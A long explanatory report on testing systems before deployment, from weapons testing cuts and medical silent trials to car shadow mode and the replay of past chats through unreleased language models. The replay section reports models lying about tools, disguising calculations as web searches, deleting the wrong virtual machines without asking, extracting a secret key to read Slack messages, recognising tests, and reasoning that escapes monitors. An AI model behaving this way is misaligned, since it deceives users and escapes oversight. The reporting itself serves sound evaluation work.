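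Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the saving at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It had also found problems with the testing system itself, and in December 2025 it urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and test in shorter cycles. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations. But earlier and more frequent testing needs testers, so these findings are a better argument for reforming testing than for shrinking the office.

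The case against the cuts rests mainly on accounts from the remaining staff, who told GAO that they had more programmes to cover than before, some in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months. Warren and her fellow lawmakers present the increased risk as GAO's own finding, but GAO attributes it to the staff. Those staff have an interest in a larger office, but they also know its work best. GAO documents a loss of capacity but no weapon that failed because of it, though such a failure might not appear until the weapon reached combat.

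The staff were also concerned that the services could avoid operational and live-fire testing by buying weapons through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition. According to Warren's office, only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route were under the Director's oversight in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO asked lawmakers to consider putting such projects explicitly within the Director's authority, but made no formal recommendations.

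Congress has tried to protect the office. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. Another instruction gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had missed that deadline by May 2026. The House's defence bill for the following year contains a section on the office's deputy directors, according to BillSponsor.

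By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website. *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes the removal to fear that enemies would use AI to exploit the reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation in August. A list of a weapon's faults is useful to an enemy, but these reports were already unclassified, and many had been public for years. Removing them therefore does little to keep old faults secret, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone has fixed them.

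## Shadow deployment: live inputs, withheld outputs

The Patriot's testers could not reproduce the ordinary air traffic over Iraq. A shadow deployment avoids this problem because the new system receives real cases as they arrive, while people or an older system still make every decision.

### How it works

An airline could put a new chatbot through a shadow deployment in five steps:

1. Copy each customer's message to the chatbot as it reaches staff, along with the booking records.
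2. Run the chatbot while staff deal with the customer in the usual way.
3. Block its outputs. Its answers go into a log that neither staff nor customers can see, and any refund it tries to issue has no effect.
4. Wait for the true outcome, such as a ruling on whether the customer was entitled to a refund.
5. Compare the log with the outcome.

Staff make mistakes too, so their answers are a poor substitute for the outcome. Someone can check a fare rule within minutes, but checking a medical prediction may take months.

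Shadow deployment comes between retrospective validation and a pilot. Retrospective validation is quicker than shadow deployment. Researchers run the system on old records whose outcomes they already know, but the records may differ from the data the system will receive in use. In a pilot, a few staff see the outputs and may act on them, which can reveal how people respond, but a wrong answer can do harm. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that hospitals can use shadow deployment to choose the risk score that should trigger an alert and to find out whether the system fits into their daily work.

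### A kidney model that failed its silent trial

The clearest published example comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Some cases clear up without treatment and others need surgery. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed, with obstruction defined as the child eventually having an operation.

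From August to December 2020, doctors treated their patients as usual while a separate team ran the model on images from each visit. The doctors did not see the predictions. The researchers later looked up which children had gone on to surgery.

In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it did not flag.

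| Model | Test images | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random 20% of the original set | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Image files also converted | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained with the first trial's data | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

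In the first silent trial the model flagged every kidney. A report that counted only missed cases would have given it a perfect score.

The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The main cause was the third, a difference in the image files. The original images were processed JPEGs, a format that discards some detail, but the new ones were PNGs, which keep every pixel. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

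That score was weak evidence of a repair, because it came from the same images that the researchers used to find the fault. The second silent trial was a better check because it used 711 new kidney scans from 202 patients. The repaired model scored 0.91, or 0.92 without age and side. But on these figures, only about a fifth of the kidneys it flagged were obstructed.

The original test could not have revealed the fault because it used a random fifth of the original collection, so its images had the same format and patient mix as the training images. A larger random sample from that collection would have had the same problem and made the researchers more confident in a wrong result.

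Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that comparing the two populations beforehand could have saved time and resources. Comparing ages and sides would have shown real differences, but correcting for them had almost no effect. The useful check would have been of file formats. Somebody would have had to think of that check, whereas a silent trial can expose a problem that nobody has thought to look for.

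### The Epic sepsis model

By contrast, hundreds of hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had shown how well it worked. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, had released the model in 2018.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76–0.83 Epic had reported. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of hospitalisations. By these figures, only about one in eight of those alerts was correct.

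Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on a definition based on billing codes rather than the one that mattered to patients. The tool also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65.

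A short silent trial could have revealed the weakness. With 200 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 33% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Michigan's hospital saw that many cases in less than a month.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently. Across the sites, the new version scored 0.82–0.92 and the old one 0.65–0.84. Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

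Late data limited the new version too. Epic advises against relying on its score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before their blood count was back. The old records would include the blood count, so a careless retrospective test could count warnings that the model could not have given in time.

Another difficulty with testing a model after its alerts have gone live is that the alerts can affect the outcomes used to judge it. The researchers' definition of sepsis required, among other things, that doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's measured accuracy. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*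 (2024) had the same difficulty with the original version. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, but both versions sent alerts, so the comparison cannot show what the rate would have been without alerts.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale, since a silent trial is easy before staff rely on a system and may be impossible afterwards.

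### What silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues (Nature Health, 2026), included 75 of the 891 articles found in a search for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all the trials reported AUROC or similar measures of prediction. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles contained relatively little about how people would use the system or what patients and staff thought of it.

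A system can have a good AUROC and still be unusable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction was counted separately, with roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses deal with alerts one at a time, so the per-prediction score is closer to what the ward would experience.

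Some shadow deployments also don't wait for the true outcome. For *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a system silently on 13,802 X-rays at seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Greater Manchester to learn which findings should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. Following up every patient would have taken too long, so they assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer and measured sensitivity on 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed cancer.

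The shortcut was reasonable for estimating workload. The preferred settings flagged 22% of the X-rays, and varying the assumed cancer rate between 0.5% and 2% barely changed the estimated specificity. But all 1,282 patients had an original report that described an abnormality, so the study could not show how often the system would find a cancer that the radiologist had missed.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants these trials to be mandatory. Guidelines would have to come first, because without them a hospital could meet the requirement just by publishing an AUROC.

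### The missing reaction

Shadow deployment's main weakness is that it cannot show whether people would rely too much on the outputs, ignore them or change their decisions. Joshi and colleagues argue that medical AI helps only if it leads to better decisions and those decisions improve patients' health.

Suppose doctors recognise 70% of sepsis cases in time without help, and a model in a silent trial catches 60%, with no relation between the cases it misses and the ones they miss. If the doctors keep looking as carefully as before and act on every alert, they will catch 88%. If false alarms lead them to ignore nine alerts in ten, they will catch about 72%. If they stop looking and rely on the model alone, they will catch 60%, fewer than they did without it. The silent trial's results would be the same in all three scenarios.

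A field test of crash warnings shows how much people can react to a system's outputs. The US Department of Transportation reports that 108 drivers drove for 12 days without warnings and then for 28 days with them. They drifted out of their lanes 14.6 times per 100 miles without the warnings and 7.6 times with them. Some of the drop may have come from drivers growing used to the car, because they all had the warnings second. A log of withheld warnings could not have shown any improvement, because the drivers would never have received them.

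People's reactions to a system's outputs can also cause harm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive trust in automation, too many alerts and feedback loops among the failures that may appear only once a system is in use. The review found only 18 studies of medical AI after development, and little direct evidence from live use.

Withholding the outputs can even leave the true outcome unknown. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an expensive ultrasound scan. If a silent model flags a patient whose doctor sees no need for a scan, nobody orders one and nobody learns whether the flag was correct, even though the model could be most useful for such patients.

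### Shadow mode in cars

Carmakers face a similar problem, because a car's movements affect what its sensors detect next. Tesla has run driving software in "shadow mode" on customers' cars for years. In a letter to California's motor vehicle department, the company described features that ran in the background without moving the controls, and said it could draw on billions of miles of driving from hundreds of thousands of cars (quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, February 2018).

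The letter also said that Tesla had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's roads in 2017, so it had no disengagements (occasions when the automatic system stops driving or a person takes over) to report. Shadow mode did not count as autonomous driving under state law, so a very large test produced no public count of failures.

Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) explains that Tesla compared what its software would have done with what the driver did. Agreement with a driver can be a poor measure of safety. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) tested whether models that agreed more closely with recorded expert driving also drove better in a simulator. The usual measure of error identified the best-driving model in only 6 of 12 comparisons, while a better measure did so in 10.

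Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If hidden emergency-braking software would have braked and no crash followed, braking may have been unnecessary, or the driver may have swerved just in time. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, note that a simulation can settle this by running the same scene with and without braking. For recordings from the road, they suggest combining an automatic method with human judgement.

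Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, developed a fuller version of shadow mode. A virtual car receives the real car's sensor data and steers itself through a virtual world. Once it drifts from the real car, the data no longer match its position, so Wang recalculates other objects' positions relative to the virtual car and limits how long each virtual car runs. The recalculation can correct a pedestrian's position but doesn't account for how the pedestrian would have reacted to a real car in the virtual car's place, such as by stepping back.

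A test is open-loop if the system's actions do not affect its later inputs, and closed-loop if they do. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) suggests that small deviations in an open-loop test may "snowball" into failures once the system is driving. But it also reports that newer measures that account for safety ranked driving systems in much the same order as closed-loop tests, with a correlation of 0.90. That figure comes from only eight systems, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5.

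### An agent that would have changed its own inputs

An AI agent in shadow deployment can diverge from real events with its first action. Suppose a customer asks an airline to move them to an earlier flight. The employee handling the request finds a free seat before changing the booking, while the shadow agent tries to cancel the old booking first. The log records the attempt, and a reviewer can see that this was a risky first step. But the shadow deployment blocks the cancellation, so the developer has to decide what the agent should see next.

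If the agent continues to receive live inputs, it will find that the booking it tried to cancel is still there. It will also read the customer's answer to a question that the employee asked but the agent didn't. It may try to cancel again or conclude that the booking system is broken. Neither response is much evidence of what the agent would do in actual use.

The developer could instead simulate a successful cancellation and the customer's replies. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposes something similar for cars, switching from recorded traffic to simulated traffic when the system's behaviour differs too much from the original driver's. The agent then sees results consistent with its actions, but the rest of the test is simulated and may be unrealistic.

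A third option is to return the agent to the employee's position after every step and ask only what it would do next. Every input is real, but the agent never deals with the results of its own actions. The airline would not learn what the agent would do if it cancelled the booking and then found that the earlier flight was full. The agent might tell the customer at once, or buy a much more expensive ticket without asking.

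Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of departing from the employee's course at each step, only 35% of sessions will still match after ten steps and 12% after twenty. The developer cannot simply discard the sessions that diverge, because those that still match are probably the easiest.

Shadow deployment suits an agent that makes one decision per case, such as sending each complaint to the right department. When an agent carries out a long task, shadow deployment provides good evidence about its first consequential action but much weaker evidence about later ones.

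### Whether it is harmless

A shadow deployment is safe only if the block covers everything the system can affect. An agent that is only allowed to look things up could still send a customer's name to an outside website, or slow down a booking system that staff are using. Even a perfect block does not protect privacy, because the system still receives people's data. Kwong and colleagues limited this risk by running their model on a local computer that sent nothing over the internet. Bramley and colleagues anonymised their data before analysis.

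People in a shadow deployment often do not know about it. The Manchester project counted as a service evaluation, so it did not need formal ethical approval, and its organisers judged it unnecessary to involve patients. Tesla's Autopilot director said that the company often installed an "inert" feature on all its cars worldwide to see how it performed (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments*, 2016). A car's sensors can also record pedestrians, who have not agreed to it.

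The low physical risk is a good reason for lighter rules than for experiments that change what users receive, but not for keeping the trial secret. In Toronto, Kwong and colleagues asked families about using AI in their child's care. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported it. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. A notice explaining that the doctor will not see the predictions would partly address these concerns without affecting the trial's results.

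The hardest ethical problem arises when the silent system is right and the clinician is wrong. Suppose the system logs a lung mass on an X-ray that a radiologist has reported as normal. The patient is getting the same care as they would without the trial, but the hospital now has a warning that might save their life, and an employee who reads it in time can hardly justify ignoring it.

A duty to act on every warning would defeat the purpose of the trial, because nobody yet knows whether the warnings are accurate. In Toronto's first silent trial, the model wrongly flagged all 387 unobstructed kidneys. Following up those warnings could have exposed infants to catheters and radioactive tracers they did not need. But asking a second radiologist to look at an existing X-ray costs little and poses almost no risk to the patient. The case for acting is therefore strongest when the possible illness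 is serious and treatable and the check is harmless.

A hospital can prepare for this by appointing a clinician outside the trial to review the most serious disagreements promptly. The clinician would judge the X-ray afresh instead of trusting the system. The review would need a narrow scope because, at Manchester's preferred settings, the system would have flagged about 50 X-rays a day across the seven trusts. A hospital could limit the review to findings that might need urgent action, which Bramley and colleagues put in a separate "critical" category.

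If such a review leads to treatment, the system has influenced the outcome, as a live sepsis alert can. This weakens the evidence, so researchers should report those patients separately. Anonymising the data at once or sealing the log until the outcomes are known would avoid the problem, but would also make it impossible to warn anyone in time.

Withholding a system's outputs becomes harder to defend the longer the system outperforms clinicians. A hospital could set the number of cases in advance, such as the 200 sepsis cases in the earlier calculation, and decide whether to start a pilot when it reaches that number.

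## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A replay test puts past conversations through a new model. Unlike a shadow deployment, it doesn't have to wait for new cases to arrive, so a developer can test the model on hundreds of thousands of conversations before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI described its version, deployment simulation, in June 2026, and had already used it to inform release decisions by then.

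### From old conversation to forecast

Williams and colleagues tested the method on ChatGPT in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
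4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each kind, and count how often each appears. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer asked an airline's old chatbot about baggage and then about bereavement fares. The replay would keep the old chatbot's answer about baggage and replace its answer about fares with one from the new chatbot. The new chatbot would respond as if it had written the baggage answer itself.

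Finalizing the grading instructions before release prevents the researchers from redefining "lying about tools" afterwards, which could make almost any forecast look accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The study included only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, coding sessions, other companies' products built on the models, and chats with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only ordinary chat.

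The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background.

### Predicting which failures become more common

OpenAI's usual safety tests include prompts chosen to be difficult, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared replay with these prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). When kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts do not cover are included, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

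The comparison is encouraging, but the evidence for replay is weaker than the percentages suggest. The difficult prompts missed six cases, three of which concerned extremism, where the prompts had never produced a failure from any model and so could not register a change. Without those three cases, replay would be right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases were also retrospective. The researchers made forecasts without seeing the outcomes only for the other four, which came from GPT-5.4. Replay got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two.

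For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts were right nine times, so neither was much better than chance. This matters because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot.

### Predicting how often failures occur

OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or about 7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than that and others much worse:

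| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

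The method's best forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between releases, and replay predicted the new level almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off sums as web searches. Replay underestimated that rate by a factor of 21, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

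Williams and colleagues compared replay with forecasts based on that assumption for all 20 behaviours. Replay was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measured how improbable each forecast made the observed number of failures, so it gave most weight to errors on common behaviours, and a few of these behaviours determined which method scored better. Replay's largest advantage was on lying about tools, and its largest disadvantage was on stating facts the model had indicated were untrue. Replay would have scored better overall without the latter, but there is no good reason to exclude it.

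Replay predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues think their test setup added a roughly constant error, which matters most when rates change little.

They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across three releases. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

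### A forecast revised after release

Williams and colleagues preregistered their GPT-5.4 study, publicly filing their forecasts and statistical tests before seeing the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same behaviours, measurement period and statistical tests. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

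The researchers then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made replay look better by comparison. One had made the forecasts from difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of knowingly false statements at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to replay if neither method were really better. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

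| Forecasts | Replay closer than old rates | p | Replay closer than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value for the final comparison with difficult prompts is just below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not be called confirmatory. A confirmatory test follows a plan fixed in advance, and here the researchers changed the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The corrections were justified and made replay look worse, so there is little reason to suspect manipulation. Still, the p-value is so close to the threshold that one more correction could put it on either side.

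The March forecasts are the only ones OpenAI could have used to decide whether to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either rival. The April forecasts are fair evidence of what the improved method can do, since nobody had seen the answers.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

A replay can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model send different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by also replaying GPT-5.4 through its own conversations. If the forecast came from GPT-5.2's conversations, then:

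forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations, replayed) × (rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations, replayed ÷ real rate)

The first factor compares the same model in the same test environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The second compares GPT-5.4's real behavior with a replay of its conversations, so it measures the effect of the environment. The errors can cancel. If an unfaithful environment doubled the rate and outdated inputs halved it, the forecast would be correct by luck.

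Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed answers with different software from ChatGPT's own, a mismatch they have since fixed.

That is good news for OpenAI, since a company can fix its own software but can't control what users type. A developer can also measure the environment's error before each release by replaying the current model through its own past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be noise.

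Changed inputs may matter more than this study suggests. The models were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart, yet misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, but now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

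### Whether models recognise a replay

Replays use real conversations, so they lack most of the clues that a model could use to recognize a test. Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99–100% of traditional evaluations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

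GPT-5.2's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. It included mentions of being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real replies and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming.

Replay's lower rate of such remarks is not entirely a good sign. A reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post about the study attributes the difference to tools that return errors or files that change unexpectedly, which can make a model suspect a test. Such surprises happen in real use, and the replay may have contained too few of them.

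The comparison was also an easy one, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, whereas an unreleased model has to continue a conversation that another model began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives less reassuring figures for replayed coding sessions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several older models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may be because Astra is more suspicious than they were. Even so, a developer cannot assume that every new model will treat a replay as real.

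### Simulated tools for coding agents

Ordinary chat is easier to replay than the work of a coding agent, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Each tool result depends on files and services that have since changed, so the model that imitates the tools needs a lot of information to imitate them convincingly.

Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four kinds of help:

- the recording of the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any error
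- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. A judging model saw the start of each session with a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

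This is a much better result than testers usually get when a model has to invent everything. But it means only that this judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned them against each other over eight rounds. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated sessions passed 42% of the time when the replayed model was Sol itself and 42.6% when it was Astra. Both the judge and the replayed models had changed, so the lower pass rates do not show that the simulator got worse.

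Accurate rates of misbehaviour matter more than realistic tools, and the evidence for their accuracy is thinner but favourable. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 through its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. In one real case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them without asking.

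For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used the key to read Slack messages.

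Simulated tools share a weakness with shadow deployment. If the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, the recording helps much less and the simulator must generate more without it. So the simulation is likely to be least reliable where the new model's behaviour is most novel.

### What outsiders can test

OpenAI ran all these tests on private data, so outsiders can't repeat them. Researchers elsewhere have used recorded sessions as starting points for tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this with 50 coding sessions, but they measured realism and did not forecast rates.

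WildChat can partly substitute for recent private data. Between 2023 and 2024, its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

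This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real deployment. Old conversations can evidently trigger a failure that no model had shown when the conversations were written.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error rose more for some behaviours. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which covered more models, it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

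WildChat is a much weaker guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The average forecast error for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents was about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for much of that difference, because 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11.

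Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers by replaying 10,000 WildChat prompts and having GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out that bias.

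An outside evaluator could reasonably use WildChat to look for large differences between chatbots. To forecast a failure before release, the evaluator would also need early access to the model, and only the developer can check the forecast against private conversations afterwards. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so the accuracy of forecasts based on it is unknown for other companies' products until those companies run the same check.

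### What the recordings leave out

Replay generates only one reply, though an agent's reply can include many actions. Some harms develop over several exchanges, such as a user's gradual dependence on a chatbot. Williams and colleagues respond that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That is a reasonable defence for the average behaviour they tracked, but it is less convincing for emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast. The published results do not show that the missing turns caused this error.

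The recordings also come from people who knew what the old model could do. Suppose the airline's new chatbot can issue refunds and the old one could not. Hardly anyone will have tried to talk the old chatbot into fraudulent refunds, so replaying its conversations is a poor way to estimate how often the new one would grant them. OpenAI found that changed inputs had a small effect across the GPT-5 series, but Williams and colleagues themselves warn against treating this as evidence for a model with substantially new abilities.

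Very rare failures also remain out of reach, and OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

### Reliance on the graders

The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so comparing the two does not test the grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, both figures may be ten per 100,000 when the true rate is 20. The forecast would still be useful for comparing models if the grader misses the same share of failures in each.

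That condition may no longer hold. For many kinds of dishonesty, the grader has to read the model's reasoning to tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, one of the study's main contributors, as saying that the ability to monitor reasoning "has no good substitute now". OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so some of Astra's advantage in the replayed coding tasks could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. Astra also did better in simulated workplaces, where 3.4% of its runs ended in an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised payment, compared with 18.8% for Sol. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the replay alone can't establish its size.

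Finding a new kind of failure is even harder. OpenAI simulated this for GPT-5.5's coding sessions by removing one known kind of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it gave fewer than half of them a serious rating. Staff mainly reviewed cases with that rating, so they could have missed most cases of a new problem even though the monitor had flagged them.

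Protecting users' privacy can introduce errors. OpenAI strips identifying details from conversations before replaying them, and suspected this made some of GPT-5.5's answers look like fabricated facts.

Developers also have to compare their forecasts with the real rates after release. OpenAI could not do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method too much in the meantime, but it promised to make the comparison a priority for later models. A developer that keeps improving its replay could avoid this problem by keeping the old version and running it again after the release.

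### Dependence on earlier users

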